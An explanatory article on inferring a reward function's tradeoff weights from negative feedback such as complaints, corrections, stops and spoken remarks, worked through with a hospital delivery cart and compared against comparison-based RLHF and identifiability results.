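# Learning tradeoff weights from complaints, corrections and interventions instead of demonstrations or rankings

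## Tradeoff weights and the kinds of feedback that reveal them

Tradeoff weights are numbers for how much each feature of an outcome counts relative to the others. A feature is a measured property of behaviour that people care about, such as delay or closeness to a person. Any automated system that serves people has to make these tradeoffs, even if its designers never write the weights down. For example, a delivery robot that hurries will pass closer to people, and a route planner that always picks the quickest road will sometimes send its user down an unpaved one.

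Designers can set the weights by hand or ask users for them, but asking works badly. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) imagine a traveller who gives scenery a weight of 3, traffic 2 and road surface 1. They point out that users find it hard to express their preferences this way and more natural to choose between two options.

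Researchers therefore infer the weights from what people do. Much of their work relies on demonstrations, in which a person shows how to do the task, and on comparisons, in which a person says which of two results is better. But people also provide evidence without being asked when they complain, hit the stop button, take over the controls, or push a robot off its path. These signals are negative feedback, because they arise when somebody finds the behaviour unacceptable. The open question is how far a system can learn its weights from such signals alone, and how the result compares with learning from comparisons.

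### A weighted sum and a hospital cart

A reward function is the rule that scores behaviour. It assigns a number to a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that a system goes through in one run. In most of the work on tradeoff weights the rule is a weighted sum:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the amount of the first feature over the whole run, w₁ is its weight, and so on for all n features. Engineers in planning and control usually use a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

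Real preferences are probably not linear. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) nevertheless defends the linear form, partly with arguments from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper on inferring rewards from behaviour. The linear form keeps the computation feasible, people can read it, and its features can represent whatever is not linear. If a near pass disturbs people more at night than by day, the designer can count night passes and day passes as separate features.

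Take a hospital cart that carries medicines and linen between wards. Suppose that the people on the wards, taken together, judge each run by this cost:

cost = delay in minutes + 4 × near passes to a person + 2 × noise alarms

The cart's software can measure the delay, the near passes and the alarms, but it has to learn the weights of 4 and 2.

St. Olavs Hospital in Norway runs delivery carts of this kind. They share the halls with people and ride in the lifts, which annoys the staff, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *An automated box on wheels*. A study by Mutlu and Forlizzi, included in the review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, followed a delivery robot on an acute medical ward and in an obstetrics unit. Acceptance differed, and the medical ward hardly tolerated the robot because it kept interrupting the work. Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues (2024), in *New colleague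 or gimmick hurdle?*, reviewed 40 studies of hospital robots and found organisational matters at the core of most barriers to their use. The three-term cost leaves much of this out. For instance, it has no term for a blocked lift, which has the same effect as giving blocked lifts a weight of zero.

### Why only the ratios matter

Only the ratios between the weights affect which route the cart chooses. Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies every route's cost by ten, so the same route still has the lowest cost. A reward with n features therefore has n − 1 unknowns, as Shi and Knox note. Giving a minute of delay a weight of 1 sets the scale for the cart's other weights. One near pass is as bad as four minutes of delay, and one noise alarm is as bad as two.

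The cart now has three possible routes, none of which sets off an alarm. The table shows their costs under the true near-pass weight of 4 and under two wrong weights.

| Route | Delay (minutes) | Near passes | Cost if the weight is 4 | Cost if it is 2 | Cost if it is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 14 | 12 | 16 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 15 | 11 | 19 |
| C | 12 | 1 | 16 | 14 | 18 |

With a weight of 2, the cart takes route B, which saves three minutes but adds one near pass, a trade that the people on the ward would refuse. With a weight of 6, it still takes A, and nobody notices the error until a closed corridor rules A out. The cart then takes C, which has a true cost of 16, instead of B, which has a true cost of 15. So a wrong weight does harm only when it changes a decision, and how precise the weight needs to be depends on which routes the cart will have to choose between.

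Published reward functions have contained much worse ratios. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined research in which simulated or real cars learn to drive by reinforcement learning, or trial and error against a score. For nine reward functions, they could calculate the scores of two trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score.

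They then calculated how rare crashes would have to be before each function scored driving above staying parked. None of the nine set a stricter standard than the estimated crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would still have favoured driving for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, to which road standards hardly apply.)

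These weights came from tuning. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had started from a linear function and adjusted its weights or features until the trained car drove acceptably. Knox and colleagues argue that a designer can start training with a light crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. This addresses the concern that, under a heavy penalty, a car that still drives badly will learn to stay parked and never improve. Their argument seems right, because the weight is supposed to describe what people want, which does not change with the car's skill.

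### The signals people give

If hand tuning is this unreliable, the weights should come from the people affected. The next table lists the kinds of feedback they can give and what the cart would record for each.

| Signal | What the person does | What the cart records |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task as it ought to go | The whole route along which a porter steers the cart |
| Ranking | Puts several behaviours in order | "A, then B, then C" |
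| Comparison | Sees two behaviours and says which is better | "A over B" |
| Correction | Changes the behaviour into something they prefer | Its planned path, and the path after a nurse pushes it towards the wall |
| Intervention | Takes over control while the system is acting | The moment of the takeover and the commands that follow |
| Stop | Halts the system | The moment and place at which someone pressed the button |
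| Bare complaint | Objects, without saying what would have been better | That someone objected to this run |

The last four rows are negative feedback, and they differ a good deal in how much information they contain. A correction shows an alternative, while a stop or a bare complaint does not. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a line of robotics research that treats a person's push on a robot arm as evidence about that person's reward and updates the weights immediately. The paper adds a second kind of correction, in which the person moves things in the robot's surroundings instead of the robot.

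No single kind of feedback fully determines the reward. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of several kinds. Demonstrations constrain the reward only along the paths the expert took. Comparisons don't reveal tradeoffs that the compared options do not involve, and stops mark behaviour as unacceptable without showing what would have been best.

Comparisons have the advantage of recording exactly what the person turned down, because the software presented both options. With the other signals, the software has to rely on an assumption about what alternative the person had in mind. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat all these signals as choices from a set of options and warn that a wrong guess about an unseen set can lead to wrong conclusions about the reward.

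### Learning from comparisons

The standard way to learn from comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF can also use other kinds of feedback, so "comparison-based RLHF" is a more exact name for this method. It fits a reward function to comparisons, then trains a system to score well on that function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to Atari games and simulated robots. The method has three steps.

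The first is to collect pairs. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two video clips of the system's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and asked which was better. Contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer. For a language model, the pair is two responses to the same prompt.

The second step is to fit a reward function to the answers. People are not perfectly consistent, so the fit needs an observation model, an assumed probability of each answer given the rewards. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

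P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The probability that the person picks A is the exponential of A's reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of both options' rewards. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])), which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the person has a 50% chance of picking A. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference in points is used to predict who will win. Fitting the model means searching for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable.

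The third step is to train the system to maximise the fitted reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm generates behaviour, scores it with the reward function and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Christiano and colleagues ran all three steps at once, so people kept getting new pairs of behaviour to compare. They had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

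Language model developers adopted the same method. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes pairwise labels as the typical data for the reward stage. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers usually add a small linear layer to a language model to turn its final internal state into one score. This reward is therefore also a weighted sum, but nobody chose or named its features, and nobody can look up the weight on a minute of the user's time. RLHF is now one of several stages in training such models, along with others such as imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

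### Two comparisons for the cart

The cart's problem is small enough to solve by hand. We call the unknown near-pass weight w and assume for now that people answer without error.

If someone prefers A to B, then A must have the lower total, so 10 + w < 7 + 2w, which gives w > 3. If they also prefer B to C, then 7 + 2w < 12 + w, which gives w < 5. Any weight between 3 and 5 puts the three routes in the right order. Each answer rules out the weights that contradict it. Jeon and colleagues describe the same geometry for linear rewards, where each comparison cuts the space of possible weights in two. Comparing A with C would not narrow the range, because both routes have one near pass and w cancels out. No route sets off an alarm, so these answers give no information about the 2.

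People do make errors, and the Bradley-Terry model takes them into account. A route's reward is its cost with the sign reversed, so A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1. If one unit of reward equals one minute, each of the two answers above had a 73% chance of coming out as it did. More than a quarter of the time, a person with exactly the right weights would have picked B over A and pointed the cart to a value below 3. That is why practitioners do not treat single answers as hard limits. They compute how probable all the answers together would be under each candidate weight:

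| Near-pass weight | Probability of both answers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.26 |

The peak falls exactly on the true value because the two cut-off points, 3 and 5, happen to be equally far from it. Two answers would not normally put the peak so close to the true value, and the table shows that they rule out little.

The overall scale of the weights did not affect the choice of route, but it does affect this calculation. Doubling every weight would double the gap between A and B and raise the chance of the answer "A" from 73% to 88%. Shao and colleagues similarly observe that the size of a person's weights does not change the best plan but affects how small a difference that person can detect. Anyone fitting a reward to noisy answers has to assume or estimate how noisy they are.

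### The appeal of complaints

Comparisons are a strong baseline. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that they narrow down the weights further than demonstrations or corrections do when the answers are error-free and the pairs can be chosen freely. Researchers still turn to complaints for two practical reasons.

One advantage of complaints is that they arrive unasked, during use. With comparisons, somebody has to construct each one, find a person to answer it and usually pay for the answer. Lambert mentions data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million for RLHF, which groups that develop models in the open could not afford. A hospital that runs a cart gets complaints anyway, and they concern the corridors, shifts and patients that the cart encounters. Baur and colleagues remark that stop signals, such as safety stops on robots, are very common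 in practice but have received little attention as something to learn from.

People can also often see that something is wrong without being able to show what is right. Christiano and colleagues used a version of this argument to support comparisons. A person who could never steer a many-jointed robot through a backflip can still recognise a good one. Complaints require even less of people, since a nurse who has to jump aside for the cart can report the problem without having a second route to compare or needing to know whether a better one exists. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, call pairwise comparison a very limited way to give feedback. Their example is a household robot that arrives with general training and must learn where its owners want things put and what they want it to avoid. They would like the owners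 to be able to teach it by showing it what to do or by commenting on what it does.

This feedback is convenient to collect, but it carries less information than a choice between routes. Suppose the cart takes route B and someone complains. If a person had seen both routes and chosen A, the cart could have inferred that avoiding a near pass is worth more than three minutes. From the complaint, it can infer only that someone found seven minutes with two near passes unacceptable, and the objection could be to the passes or to the delay. Such a signal may bound a weight on only one side, and the people who complain are not typical of everyone the cart drives past.

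## Stating what a complaint implies about the weights

Before the cart can learn from a complaint, its designers need an observation model, which gives the probability of the complaint under each candidate set of weights. A complaint, unlike a comparison, doesn't specify the options being compared, so the designers have to guess them, and a different guess leads to a different weight.

### Signals as choices

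The usual starting point is reward-rational choice, the framework in which Jeon and colleagues treat every signal as a choice. The probability of a choice rises with its reward. The designers first list the options, including the ones the person passed over. They then match each option to a trajectory, a step that Jeon and colleagues call grounding. A reward function can score a route, but it cannot score a shout or the press of a button until someone decides which trajectory these stand for. The probability that the person picks option c is

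P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of the trajectory that option c stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks better options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best one. With two options and β = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The 73% chance that a person picks route A over route B falls to 62% at β = 0.5 and rises to 95% at β = 3.

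Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose the designers know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best one on average. Among the probability rules that fit this average shortfall, the exponential one has the highest entropy, meaning it adds the least further information. A larger shortfall means a smaller β.

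When β is very large, the formula reduces to the inequality that the chosen option's cost is no higher than that of any other option in the set. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, from July 2026, still models comparisons, corrections and stops this way and turns each signal into one linear inequality on the weights. In the cart's inequalities, w is again the near-pass weight.

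### Corrections and stops on route B

The cart sets off on route B (7 minutes, 2 near passes), and a nurse pushes it onto route A (10 minutes, 1 near pass). If the nurse's options were A and B, the push implies w > 3, just as picking A in a comparison would. But a comparison would have shown the nurse both delays. Somebody who pushes a cart away from a patient may not know that the push adds three minutes, and in that case the inequality does not follow.

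Jeon and colleagues also describe a fuller model, in which the person chose among all the pushes they could have given. Choosing route A then implies that it is better than every other route a push could have produced. Comparing A with route C again adds no information. But if a 15-minute detour avoids everybody, the choice of A implies 10 + w < 15, so w < 5. A correction can therefore also bound the weight from above, provided that the nurse considered the detour.

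Interpreting a stop takes more guesswork. Suppose a visitor presses the button when 2 minutes and 1 near pass of route B remain. What the cart has already done is the same either way, so it cancels out. Letting the cart continue adds a penalty of 2 + w. The penalty for stopping depends on what happens next. If the load would wait 5 minutes for a porter to collect it, the stop implies 5 < 2 + w, so w > 3.

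The same behavior from the visitor implies a different bound if the designers assume a different wait. If they assume 1 minute, they get w > −1, which is almost no information, since nobody thought that near passes were pleasant. If they assume 8 minutes, they get w > 6, which rules out the true weight of 4.

Published models differ on what a stop means. Jeon and colleagues assume that a halted robot stays where it is for the rest of the run. On a ward, the halted cart could block a doorway, and its cost has no term for that. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, assume that the person sees the whole planned path and picks when the run should end. A stop after five minutes is then also evidence that five minutes was better than four or six. This model would not fit the cart's current cost. Every term is a penalty and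 nothing after the stop counts, so it would always be best to stop at the start. To use the model, the hospital would have to add a reward for delivering the load.

The kind of signal a person uses is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid, where a person could either push a robot onto another path or switch it off. When every possible push led through lava, the simulated person switched the robot off. A learner that took the rejected pushes into account became surer that lava was bad and performed better in new grids. But a learner that assumed the simulated person had weighed the two kinds of signal against each other did badly when the person had not. A hospital should be slow to use this inference, because visitors who know only about the red button have not rejected a push.

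### Bare complaints and tolerance

Suppose the cart completes route B and somebody complains without giving a reason. Their tolerance, T, is the highest cost they will accept without objecting. The designers never see T, but the complaint implies that 7 + 2w > T. A tolerance of 12 minutes gives w > 2.5, and a tolerance of 9 gives w > 1. With a tolerance of 6, the delay alone explains the complaint, so it provides no information about near passes.

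A tolerance is a rule that links complaints to rewards, and the choice formula doesn't provide one. Ratings need a similar rule. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) lists the options for six kinds of feedback, including ratings, where every possible score for a run stands for the same trajectory, the run itself. The formula would therefore make all scores equally probable, and a low score would give no information about the reward until the designers added a rule linking scores to rewards.

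Jeon and colleagues suggest that the tolerance comes from what the person expected. They cite experiments in which people praised or punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations, and they therefore treat a punishment as a choice of the trajectory the person had expected. If the person on the ward expected route A, their tolerance is A's cost, 10 + w, and the complaint implies w > 3, the same as the correction. But as the cart improves, people will probably come to expect more of it, so a run that drew no complaint in March may draw one in June even though nobody's weights have changed.

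Building engineers have tried a tolerance model on real complaints. *Predicting the frequency and cost of hot and cold complaints in buildings* uses the mathematics of level crossings to predict how often the temperature will pass a given limit. *Recalibration of the complaint prediction model* (2004) tested the model on six buildings. The original version fitted poorly and predicted too few complaints about heat. After recalibration, the correlation between predicted and actual complaints was 0.49.

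The recalibrated model also predicted that raising the average temperature by 3°F would multiply complaints about heat by 5.3. They actually rose by a factor of 2.4. The study attributes the gap to underreporting (see "Correcting for who complains and what they can see"), which the chief engineer had noticed. These results are discouraging for the cart, because temperature is a single feature that anyone can measure, while the cart has three features to separate.

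A complaint may also have nothing to do with weights. *Statistical analysis of unsolicited thermal sensation complaints in commercial buildings*, which covers 690 buildings, attributes most such complaints to faulty or poorly controlled heating and cooling systems. Differences in preferred temperature mattered less. If a cart with a faulty sensor brushes past a patient, the hospital should repair the sensor, because raising the near-pass weight would only make the cart slower.

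### Complaints in words

Many people who complain give a reason. "Too close" names a feature and a direction, so the designers don't have to guess whether the person objected to the delay.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, turn remarks into weights by splitting each one into a sentiment score and the features it is about. They distinguish three cases:

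- A verdict such as "Not a good move" is about everything in the run, so on route B it would count against seven minutes and two near passes together.
- An instruction such as "You should have gone to the living room" is about the features of the alternative it names.
- A description such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" is about one feature directly.

A linear regression then finds the weights that best explain the scores.

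To see which forms people use, Sumers and colleagues had 104 pairs play ten rounds of a game. One player collected coloured shapes without knowing their values, and the other, who knew the values, sent advice. Verdicts appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in 6%. The advisers began with descriptions and moved to verdicts as their partners improved. Hospital staff have less reason to teach than these advisers had, so a hospital should expect many of their remarks to be bare complaints.

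Even "too close" shows only that near passes are bad, not how many minutes it is worth spending to avoid one. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) infer more from such remarks by considering what the person could have said instead. Someone who tells a robot arm to "move farther from the stove" probably prefers a path farther from the stove. They also chose that remark over one about speed or height, so the change they named would probably help more than the others. With the cart, a person would say "too close" rather than "too slow" if one fewer near pass were worth more to them than the minutes they would have asked the cart to save by saying "too slow". The complaint then implies w > 3 if that is three minutes and w > 1 if it is one, so the designers again have to supply the number of minutes.

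Yang and colleagues compared this method with learning from comparisons. Ten people watched a robot arm fetch a spoon that hung above a pan, and each gave 20 rounds of feedback with each method. Remarks led to subjective scores that were 23.9% higher on average and took 11.3% less time per round, including typing. However, eight of the ten participants found comparisons convenient, while only six found remarks convenient. The system also had to learn in advance what remarks meant, from 321 recorded movements paired with sentences, and it could not handle remarks about objects missing from that data. The study supports using remarks over comparisons, but it did not test unprompted complaints, because participants were asked to comment after every movement.

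Recommender systems face the same problem when users critique a suggestion. In *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who keeps disliking horror films and explains that they have too many jump scares. A system given only the dislikes may stop recommending horror altogether, even though the viewer would enjoy psychological horror. Zhang and colleagues want language models to sort such remarks into soft constraints, which count against an item, and hard constraints, which exclude it. They also propose measuring the share of recommended items that contain nothing the user has said they dislike. Their position paper has no experiments, but the distinction between soft and hard constraints matters for the cart. If "too close" were a hard constraint, it would rule out routes A, B and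 C, since each has at least one near pass, and the cart could not deliver the linen.

A complaint can also show that the list of features is wrong. "It's blocking the lift" refers to something the cart's cost function leaves out, so no value of w can represent it. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses language models to edit a robot's features in response to spoken or written corrections. The system can add a missing feature, broaden one that is too specific or mask one that is irrelevant. The robot then learns its reward from demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (2025) infers from a remark such as "Stay away from my laptop" which parts of the scene matter, and it uses demonstrations to clear up vague wording. Both methods still need someone to show the robot the task.

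### When the assumed options are wrong

Several studies from 2020 to 2022 measured how much damage a wrong observation model does. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, ran simulations in four grid worlds that contained lava and a goal. A simulated person took the best path available, and a robot inferred the reward from that path while assuming a different set of available paths. The researchers sorted the errors into five classes, according to how the two sets overlapped and whether the person had access to the best path. They measured regret, the true reward that the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right set.

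The median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong set often did no harm. The mean was between −0.04 and 0.23 in four classes, but 2.06 in the fifth, where the worst case reached 24.7 on a scale where the goal was worth 2. In that class, the robot wrongly believed that the best path was open to the person and overlooked some of the paths that were actually open. The person might take the less bad of two terrible paths, and the robot would compare it only with better ones. It would then infer that the person liked lava and long walks, when the person actually disliked both.

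In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) describe a similar failure with a joystick-controlled arm. If the arm's software assumes that users can hold a cup of coffee level, a user who cannot help spilling most of it will teach the arm to spill. They prove that, for people who choose without error, overestimating a person's options can at worst make the robot certain of a wrong reward, while underestimating them can at worst teach it nothing. They also had ten students steer an arm through three tasks that the controls prevented them from doing well. A learning algorithm that compared the students' attempts only with similar or simpler movements recovered the true weights more accurately than one that assumed they could have made any movement.

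The two papers give opposite advice. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set, because that makes their worst class less likely and because a set that was too large helped slightly when the person had the best path available. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend assuming a small set, because their joystick users did not have the best movement available. People who complain on a ward seldom know the cart's route map, so they resemble the joystick users, and the smaller set looks safer.

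Suppose the detour takes only 13 minutes and the nurse has never heard of it. At the true weight of 4, it would be the best route, with a cost of 13 against 14 for A. The nurse pushes the cart from B to A, which is the right choice between those two. If the designers include the detour among the nurse's options, the push implies both w > 3 and w < 3. The choice formula with β = 1 then gives w = 3, at which all three routes have a cost of 13, so the cart would not favor A over B even after the nurse's correction.

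### When the assumed reliability is wrong

Designers also have to assume a value for β. Researchers often leave it at 1 for every kind of feedback, although answering a comparison is easier than steering a robot. Ghosal and colleagues tested this assumption in simulation. For each kind of feedback, they estimated β from the responses of simulated people whose reward functions the learner already knew, then used that estimate to learn an unknown reward. When the simulated people were erratic, this worked much better than assuming β = 1.

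Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a nurse whose true weight is 4 slips and picks B over A. At β = 1, this makes a weight of 2 look 2.7 times as probable as the true weight. At β = 5 the factor is 148, and it would take many correct answers to undo the mistake. A β that is too low only slows learning. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure to choose a low value.

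Their study with real people had seven participants, who gave comparisons and demonstrations in a grid world with deliberately slippery controls. Estimating β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The participants gave no stops, so the study provides no human value of β for stops, the signal that matters most for the cart. Measuring one would also be awkward, because the hospital would have to ask staff to pretend that a near pass is worth exactly four minutes and then see when they press the button.

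A well-chosen β also doesn't correct every kind of error. In the simulations, it helped when people thought only of the near future, but not when they misjudged how likely good or bad events were. A visitor who overestimates the chance that the cart will hit them is making the second kind of error.

### Rankings instead of single choices

In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) object that reward-rational choice cannot express that a behaviour was bad, only that another one was chosen. It may also require the learner to consider every possible trajectory. Their method, LEOPARD, represents feedback as partial orderings, which are rankings that may leave some pairs unranked, and it ranks only behaviour the learner has observed. For each item, LEOPARD applies the choice formula to a set made up of that item and everything ranked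 below it. A teacher can supply examples of bad behaviour, which LEOPARD ranks below whatever the system does.

In four simulated environments with artificial feedback, LEOPARD outperformed the standard method of training on demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. It is also attractive for complaints because it doesn't require guessing at an alternative that nobody saw. But it can lead to false conclusions about the weights. If a complaint about route B places B below the cart's other runs, then A beats B, which gives w > 3, and C beats B, which gives w > 5. The second inequality is false, because C's true cost is 16 and B's is 15. Brown and colleagues had a similar problem in one environment, where the system's own attempts could easily be as bad as the bad examples. There they ranked only the good examples above the rest, but a hospital that receives only complaints can't do this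 because it has no good examples.

The table lists what each signal about route B implies, with the comparison as a baseline.

| Signal | Assumed alternative | Implied inequality | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, A over B | Route B, as shown to the person | w > 3 | The answer was not a slip |
| Correction from B to A | Leaving the cart on route B | w > 3 | The nurse knew that A takes three minutes longer |
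| Stop with 2 minutes and 1 near pass left | Letting the cart finish, instead of a 5-minute wait | w > 3 | The person expected a 5-minute wait |
| Bare complaint | A run that costs exactly the person's tolerance, T | 7 + 2w > T, so w > 2.5 if T = 12 and w > 1 if T = 9 | The designers know T, and it stays the same |
| "Too close" | Saying "too slow", to save 3 minutes | w > 3 | "Too slow" would have meant 3 minutes |
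| Complaint treated as an example of bad behaviour | The cart's runs on A and C | w > 3 and w > 5 | All the other runs were better |

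## Checking whether the weights can be recovered

Before a hospital relies on complaints and corrections, it can check whether they could ever reveal the weights. The weights are identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single them out. If they are not, running the cart for longer to collect more of the same data will not help. The analysis here is for a ward where everyone reports every grievance and nobody makes a mistake. Real wards are not like this, and a low reporting rate can be mistaken for good behaviour (see "Correcting for who complains and what they can see").

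### The feasible region

The cart has two unknown weights, w for a near pass and v for a noise alarm. Each pair of values is a point on a graph, with w across and v up. At the start, every point with positive values is possible. The nurse's correction from route B to route A gives w > 3, which rules out everything to the left of the line w = 3. If someone later pushes the cart from route C to route B, that gives w < 5, which rules out everything to the right of the line w = 5. The remaining points form the feasible region, here a strip between the two lines. The strip has no upper end because no route sets off an alarm, so v could be any positive value.

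Two robotics papers use this picture to learn weights. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020), a user only has to push the robot in roughly the right direction, and half of all possible pushes qualify at any moment. Each of these pushes rules out part of the region, and the paper proves that the method converges to the true objective. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) adds a way for the robot to detect that the true weights lie outside its starting range.

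An empty region would also show the cart's designers that one of their assumptions was wrong, though not which one. For example, if they treat a complaint about B as proof that B is worse than C, they get w > 5. The correction from C to B gives w < 5, so no weight satisfies both.

Complaints alone can never set an upper bound on w, the near-pass weight. A complaint implies only that the run's cost exceeded the person's tolerance, T. Raising w or v can only increase that cost, so any weights that explain a complaint still explain it when they are higher. If a near-pass weight of 4 fits every complaint, so does 4,000. If the designers don't know T, they don't even get a lower bound, because a tolerance of zero explains every complaint. Corrections can bound a weight on both sides, but an upper bound on w requires somebody to push the cart towards an extra near pass to save time.

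With comparisons, the designers decide how each question divides the region of possible weights. Shi and Knox construct pairs from scratch instead of drawing them from recorded behaviour, and choose each pair so that the answer rules out a large part of the region. For n weights, the number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where κ rises with the size of the starting range and the precision required. Suppose the hospital starts with a range of 0 to 10 for w. The staff would not accept five extra minutes to avoid a near pass, but they would accept 2.5 or 3.75. These three answers narrow the range to between 3.75 and 5.

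### How much each kind of feedback rules out

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues compare the regions of possible weights that remain after each of four kinds of feedback. Their main illustration is a small grid with two kinds of cell, so the reward has two weights.

| Amount of feedback | Smallest region | Second | Third | Largest region |
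|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five signals | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Corrections | Stops |
| Unlimited | Comparisons | Corrections | Demonstrations | Stops |

Demonstrations do best at five signals because each one implies many inequalities, from the alternatives the person passed up at every step. The other signals give one inequality each. Larian and colleagues found the same order when they repeated the calculation for 1 to 20 signals, with 100 random draws for each number. By 15 to 20 signals, comparisons did nearly as well as demonstrations. Corrections and stops levelled off while their regions were still wide, because new signals mostly repeated earlier cuts.

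With unlimited data, demonstrations fall to third place. They show which run is best but never which of two poor runs is worse. Three propositions cover this case:

- Proposition 1: comparisons leave a smaller region than demonstrations, which only rank the best run above others with the same starting state.
- Proposition 2: comparisons leave a smaller region than corrections, which only rank two runs with the same starting state.
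- Proposition 3: comparisons leave a smaller region than stops, which only rank a run against the same run cut short.

Each proof has two steps. The first is to show that comparisons can produce every inequality the other signal can, so the full set of comparisons rules out at least as much. The second is to show that at least one comparison rules out something more.

Stops come last because, as a lemma shows, a stop constrains only the weights of features that occur on its own run. If someone halts the cart on a route without alarms, the stop gives no information about v, however many times it is repeated.

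The second half of the plan depends on the assumption that some comparison is not already implied by the other feedback. The paper's appendix does not prove this, but for corrections it gives a sufficient condition that includes having at least two starting states. If the cart always leaves from the hospital's only pharmacy and people can push it from any route to any other, every comparison could also arise as a correction. The two kinds of feedback then leave exactly the same region, so corrections do not fall short of comparisons in the long run.

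A second starting point can restore the difference. Suppose a run from the laundry takes 6.3 minutes and has 2 near passes. Route A starts at the pharmacy, so nobody can push the cart from the laundry run onto it, but a person can compare the two. If they prefer A, then 10 + w < 6.3 + 2w, so w > 3.7. The cart never has to choose between these runs, but the bound could matter in another building.

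Proposition 3 requires that people can also compare halted runs. If a hospital asks people to compare only completed deliveries, no comparison includes a cart stopped in a doorway, so a stop might reveal something that the comparisons cannot. The published formulas for corrections and stops also need tightening, because they include an inequality for every possible correction or stop, even those that nobody with the true weights would make. With those inequalities removed, the claim that comparisons rule out at least as much as corrections and stops holds.

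### Why stops won in the lava grid

The propositions describe a complete set of comparisons, which nobody has. Larian and colleagues also learned rewards from limited feedback in simulated grids with lava. The true weights were −8 for standing on lava, −2 for standing next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step. They used 50 layouts and kept 10 of them for testing.

With randomly drawn feedback, stops led to better performance in the test layouts than comparisons did. The simulated person stopped the robot just before it entered the lava, so the stops mostly gave information about the largest weight, the one on lava. Two randomly drawn runs seldom differed in their contact with lava, so most comparisons gave no information about that weight.

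Negative feedback has an advantage because serious problems are rare in most systems, and people stop or complain about a system where those problems occur. By contrast, a random pair of cart routes in a large hospital may differ only by a minute or two.

But the advantage depended on badly chosen comparisons. The researchers also tried an algorithm that first picks the layouts offering the most new inequalities and then picks signals within them. With this algorithm, mean regret across all 50 layouts was zero for comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, and 0.188 for stops. Stops also needed the most layouts, 12.0 on average against 7.5 for comparisons.

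### What one building can never reveal

Several layouts can be necessary because, as Larian and colleagues prove, even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the weights ambiguous. If two possible runs in a second environment differ in their features in a way that no combination of the feature differences between runs in the first can reproduce, some wrong weights agree with all the feedback from the first environment but contradict feedback from the second. The proof constructs such weights by changing the true weights in a direction that affects no choice in the first environment, far enough to reverse a choice in the second.

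For the cart, that direction is v. Routes A, B and C never differ in noise, so raising v from 2 to 50 doesn't change their costs. If the cart's estimate of v starts at zero, it stays there. Then the hospital opens a building with a noisy route (10 minutes, 1 near pass, 1 alarm) and a quiet one (11 minutes, 1 near pass). Their true costs are 16 and 15, but the cart takes the noisy route because it gives the alarm zero weight.

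A weight can also be impossible to recover even when its feature varies. If an alarm sounds at every near pass and at no other time, the two features always change together. The feedback can then show that their weights, w and v, add up to 6, but not that w is 4 and v is 2.

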